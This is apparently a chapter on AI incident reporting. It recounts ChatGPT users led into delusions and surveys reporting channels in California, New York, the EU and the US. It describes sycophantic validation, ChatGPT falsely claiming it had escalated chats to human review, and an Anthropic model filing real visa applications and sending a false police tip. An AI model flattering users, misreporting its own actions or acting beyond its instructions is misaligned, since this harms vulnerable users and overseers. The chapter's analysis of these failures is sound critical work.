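No single explanation accounts for all four cases. The evidence of self-interest is strongest for Minamata and Flint, partly because lawsuits and freedom of information requests uncovered internal documents. Prejudice is probably more common than it appears from the files, since few officials write it down as plainly as those at Love Canal expressed it.

Fixing one cause can leave the others in place. Staff trained to overcome prejudice may still work for the organization that would have to pay. An independent reviewer with no financial stake may be just as prejudiced as the staff, and a fair-minded reviewer who relies on samples from flushed taps will still reach the wrong answer. The signs in the table are reasons to look more closely at a dismissal, but a correct dismissal may also show one or two of them.

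| Explanation | Sign in the case file | Design change |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudice about the speaker | Notes describe the reporter more than the event; similar evidence from a higher-ranking source gets a different decision | Hide the reporter's identity at first review; compare decisions on similar reports; train staff |
| No shared name for the harm | Staff use an ill-fitting category or "other" | Let reporters use their own words; review "other" regularly for new categories |
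| Too high a standard of proof | Staff demand proof of cause before a cheap check; "no significant excess" appears without the study's power | Require less evidence for a check than for a costly measure; record how large an effect the study could have missed |
| Self-interest | Exclusions and doubtful judgements all favour the institution; contrary results are missing | Give the decision to someone with no stake in it; publish the terms of the investigation beforehand |
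| Unsuitable measurement | Staff cite a passing test that did not cover the reported place, time or hazard | Ask what the test would have shown if the report were true; if the same, use another test |
| Undone research | "No evidence of harm" appears without any record of a search | Record whether anyone has looked; fund independent research where a result could change the decision |
| Answering a different question | The reporter asks about safety and the reply is about compliance | Record the reporter's question and require a reply to it |

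## Chatbot users who reported delusions

In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders received puzzling emails about ChatGPT. The senders said the chatbot understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. Altman passed the emails to several senior colleagues to investigate, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The New York Times article draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

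Like the Modō villagers' request about mice, the emails didn't look like reports of harm. Their writers were apparently delighted, so anyone who sorted the messages by what they asked for would have taken them for fan mail. OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

That month a woman in Utah complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Her son was having a delusional breakdown, and she said ChatGPT was advising him not to take his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She had not told OpenAI because she could not find its phone number. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* printed her complaint after a freedom of information request.

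OpenAI had also done research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveying more than 4,000 users and studying 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. The safety researchers considered prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea lapsed for months. The colleagues' doubts were reasonable, since unhappy people may simply use a chatbot more, but OpenAI could have tried a reminder without proof that heavy use caused harm, because it would have taken little effort.

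### The April update

On 24 and 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used by default. The company had tried several candidates in *A/B tests*, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results. Users preferred the answers from the version it released and were more likely to return to it daily.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried the update and thought it was off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team set up a channel to discuss its *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a milder account, in which hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy but some felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off". In both accounts, the company released the update because the usage results were good, a decision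 OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

The A/B tests were unlikely to reveal the problem because people tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic model should do better on them than an honest one. OpenAI had also begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and it believes the changes together weakened the reward that had limited sycophancy. It had no specific test for sycophancy before release, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

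Users complained about the update immediately. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day. Flint's residents never got a response like that. But anyone could reproduce this fault with one silly question and post the answer, whereas a delusion that had grown over hundreds of private messages was much harder to demonstrate.

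Withdrawing the April update also solved less than it seemed to. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which it wanted to keep for its gains in mathematics, science and coding. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. The emails and the Utah complaint also dated from March, so the withdrawal could not have fixed whatever had prompted them.

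### Allan Brooks

On 6 May, about a week after the withdrawal, an Ontario recruiter named Allan Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and then asked ChatGPT about it. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) recounts the story day by day. Brooks suggested that mathematics took a "2D approach to a 4D world", and within 36 messages ChatGPT told him that he had "pierced the veil". When he objected that he had not finished high school, ChatGPT replied that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education.

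He and ChatGPT developed "chronoarithmics", a theory in which numbers change over time. ChatGPT claimed that the theory had broken modern encryption and urged him to warn the authorities. On 15 May he wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and others, enclosing documents that ChatGPT had prepared. He also called himself an independent cryptography researcher on LinkedIn, as ChatGPT had suggested. Only one person replied, a cryptography expert who sent him puzzles to solve with his method and then stopped responding. ChatGPT told him that a security agency was probably watching him, and he began looking through the curtains before he went out.

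Brooks spent about 300 hours on the conversation over three weeks, and the transcript runs to more than a million words. He had doubts throughout. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* in his lawsuit against OpenAI, he asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. When his brother thought he was manic, ChatGPT argued that his brother was wrong.

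He also consulted Google's chatbot, Gemini, which at first replied that the theory, if viable, would make him a historic genius. On 24 May he asked again in more neutral terms, and Gemini put the odds that his discovery was real at "approaching 0%". He spent half an hour copying each chatbot's answers to the other, until ChatGPT also wrote that none of it was real.

Brooks then demanded that ChatGPT report itself. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now", and later that it had marked the conversation for human review as a "high-severity incident". ChatGPT could do neither. Steven Adler analysed the whole transcript, with Brooks's permission, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). Although Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, he found the messages so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained the ability to report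 conversations internally. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that it had not.

A user in Pennsylvania had run into the same problem in early April and complained to the FTC. ChatGPT had falsely claimed to be contacting human support every hour about some lost work, and the user, who had dangerously high blood pressure, waited for help that never came. A false confirmation like this may be worse than having no way to report a problem, because people who believe it stop looking for a way that works.

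Rather than rely on ChatGPT's assurances, Brooks emailed OpenAI's support address, offered the full transcripts and wrote that he feared others "may not be as lucky". After several automatic replies, an agent told him that his experience highlighted "a critical failure in the safeguards". Adler told Nolan that the support team's responses, which included advice on personalisation settings, were largely generic or misdirected. Although the agent evidently understood how serious the complaint was, nobody passed it to the company's Trust & Safety team.

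Adler also ran OpenAI's safety classifiers, programs that label messages, on one conversation containing more than 200 replies from ChatGPT. They labelled 83% of the replies as over-validating, 86% as showing unwavering agreement and 91% as affirming that Brooks was unique. The rates varied between conversations, and high rates in one disturbing conversation do not show how often the classifiers would flag a harmless one. Still, OpenAI had a tool that could detect the behaviour. Adler said that its output was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", much as Michigan's health department held blood tests that it had not promptly analysed.

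### A false warning and a sound complaint

Brooks's complaint about ChatGPT was well founded, even though he had sent a false warning about encryption little more than a week earlier. A support agent who looked him up during that week or so would have found a man with no qualifications and a made-up job title who had written to the National Security Agency about codes and to an astronomer about aliens. Anyone who judged the complaint by the person making it would have dismissed it.

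The agencies were probably right not to act on Brooks's warning, but they did not need to judge Brooks himself to decide that. Someone who can break a code can prove it by decoding a message, which is what the expert who sent him puzzles was asking him to do. His complaint was just as easy to check, because OpenAI could read the transcript.

The false warning was good evidence for the complaint, because ChatGPT had helped write it and it showed what the conversation had led Brooks to do. If an agency had received several letters in the same style, a clerk might have noticed that something was wrong with the chatbot, even though none of the letters was about the chatbot.

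Some complaints to the FTC mix the two kinds of claim. A user in North Carolina alleged that OpenAI "stole my soulprint". A complaint from Washington State describes itself as "admissible testimony from within the system itself", which suggests that ChatGPT wrote part of it. But the complaint also says that on 11 April, over 71 exchanges in 57 minutes, ChatGPT repeatedly assured the user that they were not hallucinating and then took it back. OpenAI could presumably have checked this account against its records, whatever it thought of the rest of the complaint.

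Brooks's transcript proves what ChatGPT wrote, including the false promises of escalation, but it cannot by itself prove his lawsuit's claim that OpenAI's design choices caused his breakdown. OpenAI called his experience "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and had not yet filed a defence when Milton's article appeared in March 2026.

### The Human Line

Brooks posted his story in online communities, where Étienne Brisson, a business coach in Quebec, noticed it. A relative of Brisson's had spent three weeks in hospital after becoming convinced that ChatGPT was sentient. Brisson had searched Reddit for similar stories and asked the people who posted them to fill in a form. He messaged about 25 people in the first week and got around ten replies, six of which involved a death or a hospitalisation, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support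 from each other* (2026). The resulting group, the Human Line, now has about 200 members, some of them relatives of the people affected. By April 2026 it had collected 376 self-reported psychiatric emergencies involving chatbots from all the leading makers, according to Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation for The Observer.

Many members believed their case was unique. James, in New York State, had spent $900 on a computer to free ChatGPT from OpenAI. He recognised his own story a few paragraphs into a newspaper article about Brooks. In England, doctors treating a sign-maker called Jim for psychosis let him keep his devices in hospital, where he went on talking to the chatbot Grok. It took months for anyone to connect his psychosis with the chatbot. Jim raised the possibility with a mental health worker after reading about the Human Line and talking to Brisson. A man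 interviewed by 404 Media couldn't describe what was happening to his friend until he heard the phrase "AI psychosis". The phrase isn't a diagnosis, but people could search for it.

Much of this fits Phil Brown's sequence for popular epidemiology. People noticed an illness and suspected a common cause, then found one another, collected cases and brought in researchers and lawyers. Early on, members spent a lot of time studying chat transcripts, which record exposure better than anything the families in Woburn had.

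Beverly Paigen's survey at Love Canal covered healthy households as well as sick ones, but the Human Line has no neighbourhood to survey. Brisson looked for people who had already written about a crisis. His six in ten figure shows that some of the cases were very serious, but neither it nor the 376 cases measure the risk to an ordinary user. The group now mainly provides peer support, which its members may need more than another survey. University of Michigan Health's *AI chatbots spark mental health concerns, including psychosis risk* directs people who have seen such effects to a separate research coalition that collects cases.

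### Seven complaints and 560,000 users

Few people reported the problem to the government. Gizmodo's request to the FTC covered about a year and produced 93 complaints about ChatGPT. Some concerned subscriptions that were hard to cancel or fake ChatGPT sites, and one concerned bad advice on feeding a puppy. Gizmodo could not verify the complaints because the FTC had removed personal details. WIRED later obtained a larger set of 200. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* counts seven complaints to the FTC alleging that chatbots had caused or amplified delusions or paranoia, which would be 3.5% of the 200 if all seven are in that set.

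OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. The company worked with clinicians to define the signs and analysed a sample of conversations. It warns that the estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

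The main difficulty is that the condition is rare. OpenAI explains that a system that catches a useful share of real cases will also flag some users who are fine, and when nearly everyone is fine, even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms. The table uses hypothetical error rates to show how much this could matter, and assumes that 0.07% is the share of users the system flagged, with no correction for errors.

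| Real cases the system detects | Other users it wrongly flags | Real cases per million users | Real cases among 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% | 667 | about 530,000 |
| 50% | 0.01% | 1,200 | 960,000 |
| 90% | 0.06% | 111 | about 90,000 |
| 50% | 0.06% | 200 | 160,000 |

The true number could therefore be much higher or much lower than 560,000, depending on error rates that OpenAI has not published. A member of the company's expert council on well-being told The Observer that the council did not know how OpenAI had arrived at the figure. According to a Santa Clara University commentary on the estimate, Adler has warned that companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

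The estimate also doesn't cover the spring, because OpenAI's team took its sample after August 2025, by which time the company had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a less sycophantic model. OpenAI published no comparable figure for March or May. A weekly figure also understates how many people are affected over a year, unless they are the same people every week. The estimate includes people who show signs of illness, whatever the cause.

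### Whether chatbots cause the delusions

A chatbot might cause a delusion in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, worsen an existing illness, or just happen to be in use when someone falls ill. The Utah woman's complaint alleges that the chatbot worsened an existing illness, since her son already had prescribed medication. Brooks had no psychiatric history. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues include him in a series of case descriptions of delusions that chatbots amplified.

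Sceptics can reasonably argue that many ChatGPT users would have delusions even if it had no effect on anybody. Very roughly 25 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic illness each year. At that rate, some 200,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would fall ill every year regardless, and many of them would talk to it about their delusions. Illness may also cause heavy chatbot use, because a person who is becoming manic sleeps little and may well type all night. People have long had delusions about new technology. In the 1910s, psychiatric patients in Vienna believed that projectors and X-rays controlled them.

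Chatbots may also help some people. In a late 2021 survey of users of the companion app Replika, 3% volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. Replika then ran on much older technology, so this is weak evidence about GPT-4o. But a count of harms alone would leave such people out.

Unlike the X-ray machines in older delusions, a chatbot can agree with the patient. In March 2026 the neuropsychiatrist Tom Pollak and colleagues at King's College London described a common pattern in *Lancet Psychiatry*. People begin with practical questions and come to trust the chatbot, then move on to personal or philosophical subjects, where it validates whatever they say. Brooks's history fits this closely, including a practical question about whether shepherd's pie would kill his dog. But the pattern comes from people who became ill, so it cannot show how many others did the same and stayed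 well.

Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at City University of New York, tested five models in a simulated conversation with a vulnerable user who became steadily more delusional. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro consistently validated the delusions and sometimes elaborated on them. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were consistently safe, and their responses became safer as the conversation grew more disturbing. These results are good evidence that the behaviour depends on design and that companies can change it. Because no real person took part, the test did not measure illness.

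"Psychosis" may also be the wrong word for some cases. Psychiatrists usually define a delusion as a false belief that holds firm against contrary evidence. Brooks had looked for contrary evidence all along, and he gave up his belief within about an hour of asking Gemini a neutral question. He was arguably more misled than ill, since ChatGPT kept giving him fake test results. That would weaken the claim that ChatGPT caused a psychiatric disorder, but it would do little to improve OpenAI's position.

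Systematic studies were still very scarce in September 2025, and Psychiatric Times (2025) called it far too early for new diagnoses. Taken together, the later evidence makes it likely that some chatbots worsened existing delusions and plausible that they started new ones, but it doesn't show how often either happened. A more informative study might compare how often signs of psychosis appeared before and after each change of model. Minamata offered a similar comparison, since new cases appeared at the river mouth after Chisso moved its outlet. OpenAI is in the best position to run such a study because it has the conversations.

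### OpenAI's reviewers and later changes

People at OpenAI had raised the danger years earlier. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there, tested how its technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" of staff who read conversations and cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages. OpenAI says a small team reviews the conversations of users who appear to be planning to harm others, and can ban their accounts. Brooks threatened nobody, so he would not have fit that description. There is a case for keeping human review narrow, because people tell ChatGPT things they would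 not want a stranger to read. OpenAI has said it will build fully automated detection and pass only serious misuse and critical risks to human reviewers. That makes it more important for the company to respond properly when a user asks for human review, as Brooks did.

OpenAI's response to Adler's findings was that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot treats people in distress. It had made several changes by the end of October 2025:

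- GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking.
- ChatGPT encouraged people to take breaks during long sessions.
- The company began searching conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm.
- It added emotional reliance and psychiatric emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models.

In 677 difficult mental health conversations, clinicians working with OpenAI found 39% fewer undesirable responses from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Platformer points out that OpenAI's clinicians disagreed as much as 29% of the time about whether a response was desirable, so the 39% figure should be treated with some caution. Nicholls's independent results also suggest an improvement.

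OpenAI still faced commercial pressure. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers until February 2026. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a group of US states was investigating possible harm to OpenAI's users.

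Two later changes address faults that Brooks encountered. OpenAI now carries short safety summaries from one conversation to the next so that ChatGPT can consider warning signs that build up gradually. In the company's tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI has also described using AI models to search millions of conversations for faults, including ones that users point out. A complaint typed into the chat may now reach the company's researchers as data, though that does not mean a person will open a case and reply.

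OpenAI has taken its strongest action against threats of violence. It made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), and plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which a user fixates on violence. The company gave no breakdown of the referrals, so outsiders can't tell how many were false alarms.

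## Where an ordinary person can report an AI incident today

When Allan Brooks complained to OpenAI's support address, nobody passed the case on. As of December 2026, someone in his position can also write to a California state office, and starting in January 2027 they can write to one in New York. Two public databases take submissions from anyone, and the FTC still accepts consumer complaints. None of these bodies is required to reply to the person who reports an incident.

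Most countries probably offer less. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and some of those may be open only to companies.

### California's emergency office

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers *frontier models*, the most computationally expensive AI models. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with wildfires and earthquakes, runs the reporting portal. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page that leads to it, invites both developers and members of the public to report "critical safety incidents" confidentially. Sidhu and colleagues quote the law's four kinds:

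- someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and death or bodily injury results
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

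A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. An incident can qualify before any harm has occurred only if the model deceives its developer, and people outside the company would rarely see that.

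Under the section on reporting, reproduced on the legal site Counsel Stack, a reporter must give the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, whether the developer was using the model internally, and why the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. The section does not require staff to acknowledge a report, explain a decision or redirect someone who has contacted the wrong office.

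Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

All these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The exemption protects a family that describes a child's illness, and it keeps security weaknesses from people who might exploit them. But journalists cannot obtain these reports the way Gizmodo obtained the FTC's. The state may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other agencies, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

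From January 2027 the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised totals. The State of California's schedule for these reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives 1 January as the first deadline and lists none as filed. CalMatters notes that the public will not learn which models were involved. The totals also cover only incidents the office has reviewed, so they need not include reports from the public that staff decide not to review.

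### A parent's report that does not qualify

Suppose a parent reports that a chatbot told their daughter to stop taking her epilepsy medicine, and that she stopped, had a seizure and broke her wrist. This invented case resembles the complaint a Utah woman made to the FTC about her son in 2025.

Nobody gained unauthorized access to the model's weights, and the chatbot misled a child rather than its developer. One injury is also far below the threshold of more than 50 people. Even 51 injured children might not be enough, because they would have been hurt in separate conversations and bad medical advice is not one of the listed ways of causing a catastrophe. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere is also excluded. That could apply here, because bad advice about medicines is common on the internet.

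That leaves loss of control, which usually means that people can no longer direct or stop a system. The broken wrist is a bodily injury, but the chatbot was answering questions, as its maker intended, and the company could have switched it off at any time. The parent could still argue that a chatbot is out of control when it gives advice its maker forbids.

So an honest parent cannot explain why the incident qualifies. They can give up, exaggerate, or describe what happened and hope somebody reads it. As in Flint, compliance comes before safety, because the parent has to show that the incident fits the rules before anyone considers whether the chatbot is safe.

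There is a good case for a narrow definition, because the office needs to notice a rare disaster quickly and thousands of complaints about bad answers could bury the one that matters. But the burden might be light at first, since the FTC received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in about a year, fewer than two a week. Even if the burden grew, the office could keep its definition and send anyone whose report falls outside it a short reply naming a better place to complain.

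There may be no better place to report some harms. According to CalMatters, critics of SB 53 object that it leaves out disinformation, environmental damage and discrimination, as well as systems that governments use to score people for benefits or flag them for fraud.

### New York from January 2027

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the state's Department of Financial Services as saying that members of the public can report critical safety incidents once the law is in effect. The department's new oversight office, known as DIGIT, opened a portal on 10 November, but so far it only lets large developers register. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that DIGIT got its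 first full-time employee only in September.

New York's public route is almost a copy of California's. The relevant section of the law, the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), lists the same four pieces of information for a report, including why the incident qualifies. DIGIT must review developers' reports and may review the public's, and both kinds of report are exempt from disclosure. Sidhu and colleagues note that the final act also adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the parent's report would fail in New York too. DIGIT can recommend changes to the law in its first annual report, due in January 2028, and could use it to tell legislators about complaints it has no power to deal with.

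Developers in New York have 72 hours to report, instead of 15 days. The period begins when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A detailed message from a user could, in principle, be enough to start the period, so anyone who witnesses such an incident has a reason to write to the company as well as to the state, and to keep a copy.

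The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation, such as failing to report an incident, and up to $3 million for each later one. Injured people cannot sue under the act, though they may still be able to sue under other laws. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a new unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

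James's office also has a whistleblower portal that accepts anonymous complaints. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) describes an alert inviting anyone with inside knowledge of AI development to use the portal. That invitation does not cover the parent, who has a transcript and can describe the child's injury but has no inside knowledge.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to let certain employees raise concerns anonymously within the company, and to update those employees every month on the investigation. The law doesn't entitle members of the public who report a concern to similar updates.

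### What the New York law leaves out

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, J. Nathan Matias and Baobao Zhang (2026) welcome the RAISE Act but think it covers the wrong set of systems. The act defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Training compute is a poor measure of what an *AI agent*, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, can do once somebody has given it access to a bank account. Matias and Zhang would judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has.

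They also point to *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. The developer cannot see what happens on other people's computers, so it may have nothing to report. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the businesses that build products on a model. This would also help ordinary people report incidents, since they usually know an app's name but not whose model it runs on.

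The memo is more about what the state can learn than about lay reporters, but two of its other arguments affect them. It argues that the act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, which the state could counter by making reports cheaper to file and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest. It also argues that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that nobody has a reliable way to prevent this. ChatGPT's false assurances to Brooks are a simple reason not to accept a system's own account of an incident.

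### The European Union

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk AI system or markets it under its own name, to report any "serious incident". This means an incident that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Serious injury to one person is enough, and the clause on rights can cover discrimination, but near misses do not count.

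The provider has two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, ten to report a death and 15 to report any other serious incident. It must report once it finds a reasonable likelihood that its system was the cause, even without proof. Under that rule, Chisso could not have waited for somebody to identify the poison before reporting.

But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, and an ordinary chatbot is not normally one. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for those uses until December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. On that timetable, Article 73 covers few systems yet. Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue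 delay. The epilepsy case could qualify if the harm was serious enough and the chatbot ran on such a model.

A private person cannot file an Article 73 report, but under Article 85 anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the act can complain to a national market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures. This is a stronger obligation than California's "may review", though Article 85 does not guarantee the complainant a reasoned decision. The complaint must also concern a breach of the act, so Article 85 does not cover harm caused by a system that complies with it.

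Article 86 does create a duty to answer. If a lender used a high-risk system in deciding to refuse someone a loan, for example, that person can ask the lender to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article would not help someone harmed in a conversation with a chatbot, and it too depends on the delayed rules.

### The federal process for developers

The US government began building its own reporting system in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by models it was testing. One model, told to fill out a practice copy of a government form, found the real State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose such incidents immediately. The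 force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for labs to report them.

The day after Michael's appointment, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. The practices define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. The definition applies even if nobody outside the company is affected. The agencies also want to hear about near misses, which the EU's definition leaves out.

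The epilepsy case would not qualify, because bad advice is not an action that defeats the operator's controls. The process is also for developers, even though outsiders sometimes have the evidence first. In July another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the department in early October. The police had held the tip for about two months, but a reporting channel would have helped them only if they had suspected that an AI system wrote it.

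### Public databases and the news

The AI Incident Database has a "Submit" link on its front page and lists incidents numbered up to at least 1,697. Its definition of an incident is broad enough to cover the epilepsy case. In one recent entry, an AI medical scribe, a program that writes up appointments, falsely recorded that an Australian patient used psychedelic mushrooms. No state office in the United States would count that error as a critical safety incident.

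Knowing what to submit is difficult, because the latest entries on the front page all rely on a news article or a prosecutor's press release. One entry, added in September 2026, is about an arrest that a local television station covered in October 2022. A parent who had a transcript but no news coverage would be an unusual contributor.

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository also accepts public submissions. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of an incident as an event "that becomes public" and causes or potentially causes harm. By that definition, a private injury is not an incident until someone publicises it.

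The OECD's monitor relies entirely on the press, and the Brooks case shows how much this can delay a record. Brooks learned on 24 May 2025 that his theory was false. The monitor's entry, *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man*, lists seven articles, the earliest a New York Times story published 11 weeks later, on 8 August. Until then, the monitor had no coverage to draw on. The story appeared the day after OpenAI replaced the model Brooks had been using, so the entry could not have warned anyone before the replacement.

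The monitor worked well once the press had covered the case. Software classified it as an incident involving injury to health, and the entry groups the seven articles so that they do not count as seven victims. But the number of entries still depends on what editors find interesting. Brooks had a full transcript and a dramatic story, while a girl who broke her wrist after a seizure might not make the local paper.

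Databases like these help researchers and let people find others with the same problem. But their operators cannot order a company to hand over its records or change a product, and they are not obliged to act on a report, however good it is.

### Reporting to the company

The developer is the only recipient that usually has the conversation on file and can change the model. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a way to contact them, but does not require them to reply. A ChatGPT user can rate an answer with a thumbs-down or write to customer support. A rating may influence later training, but neither route guarantees that the developer will make a decision about the report and share it with the user.

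Companies also reveal little about what happens to the reports they receive. A Stanford University group that tracks transparency in the industry found that only three of the 13 companies it studied regularly reported incidents, according to a December 2025 CalMatters article. California and New York have since added requirements to report to the state, but these apply only to critical safety incidents, so companies don't have to report complaints like the parent's.

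### The channels compared

| Channel | Can the public report? | What qualifies | Must anyone reply? | Who sees the report | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California emergency office | Yes | Critical safety incidents | No | The office; other authorities if it passes the report on | Anonymised totals of reviewed incidents, from 2027 |
| New York's DIGIT | From 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | No | DIGIT; other authorities if it passes the report on | Anonymised totals of reviewed incidents, from 2028 |
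| New York attorney general's portal | Only people with inside knowledge | Unsafe or possibly illegal AI development | No | Attorney general's office | No regular publication |
| EU, Articles 55 and 73 | No, providers only | Serious incidents | Not to the public | AI Office or national authorities | No individual reports |
| EU, Article 85 | Yes | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | Authority must consider the complaint; no reasoned decision promised | National authority | No individual complaints |
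| US federal process | No, developers only | Control incidents, near misses, breaches and hacks | Not to the public | Federal agencies | Not settled |
| FTC complaint | Yes | Any consumer complaint | No | FTC and other law enforcement | Redacted complaints, on request |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | Alleged harm or near harm | No | Editors, then everyone | Accepted entries |
| AIAAIC Repository | Yes | Public events that cause or could cause harm | No | Editors, then everyone | Accepted entries |
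| OECD monitor | No, it collects news | Harm, with potential harm listed separately | No | Everyone | Entries based on press articles |
| Developer's customer support | Yes | Anything | No | Company staff | Nothing, unless the company chooses |

In the United States, none of the channels in the table requires anyone to give a member of the public a reasoned answer. That applies to a user led into a delusion by a chatbot, a parent whose child followed dangerous medical advice, a bystander who notices a near miss, and a police department that receives a false tip from an AI system. Even someone who reports a catastrophe to California has no right to a reply. In the EU, an authority must at least consider a complaint about a breach of the AI Act, and people judged by high-risk systems will be able to demand an explanation once the delayed rules apply. Otherwise, an injured person can sue, as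 Brooks did, and the company then has to respond in court. Few people can afford to sue, and a near miss usually gives no grounds for it.

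## Designing the report form and deciding who may use it

California's portal asks anyone reporting an AI incident to explain why it counts as a critical safety incident. A parent whose child was hurt after following a chatbot's advice cannot honestly answer that. A form that began by asking what happened would suit the parent better, but it would also attract more reports that lead nowhere, so its designer needs evidence that reports from the public are worth reading.

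### What patients added to drug safety reports

British health professionals have reported suspected side effects of medicines through the Yellow Card Scheme since 1964. In October 2005 the scheme opened to patients and their representatives. *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Avery, Anderson and colleagues, 2011) compared patients' reports with professionals' reports from the next two years, 26,129 in all.

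| | Patients | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 5,180 | 20,949 |
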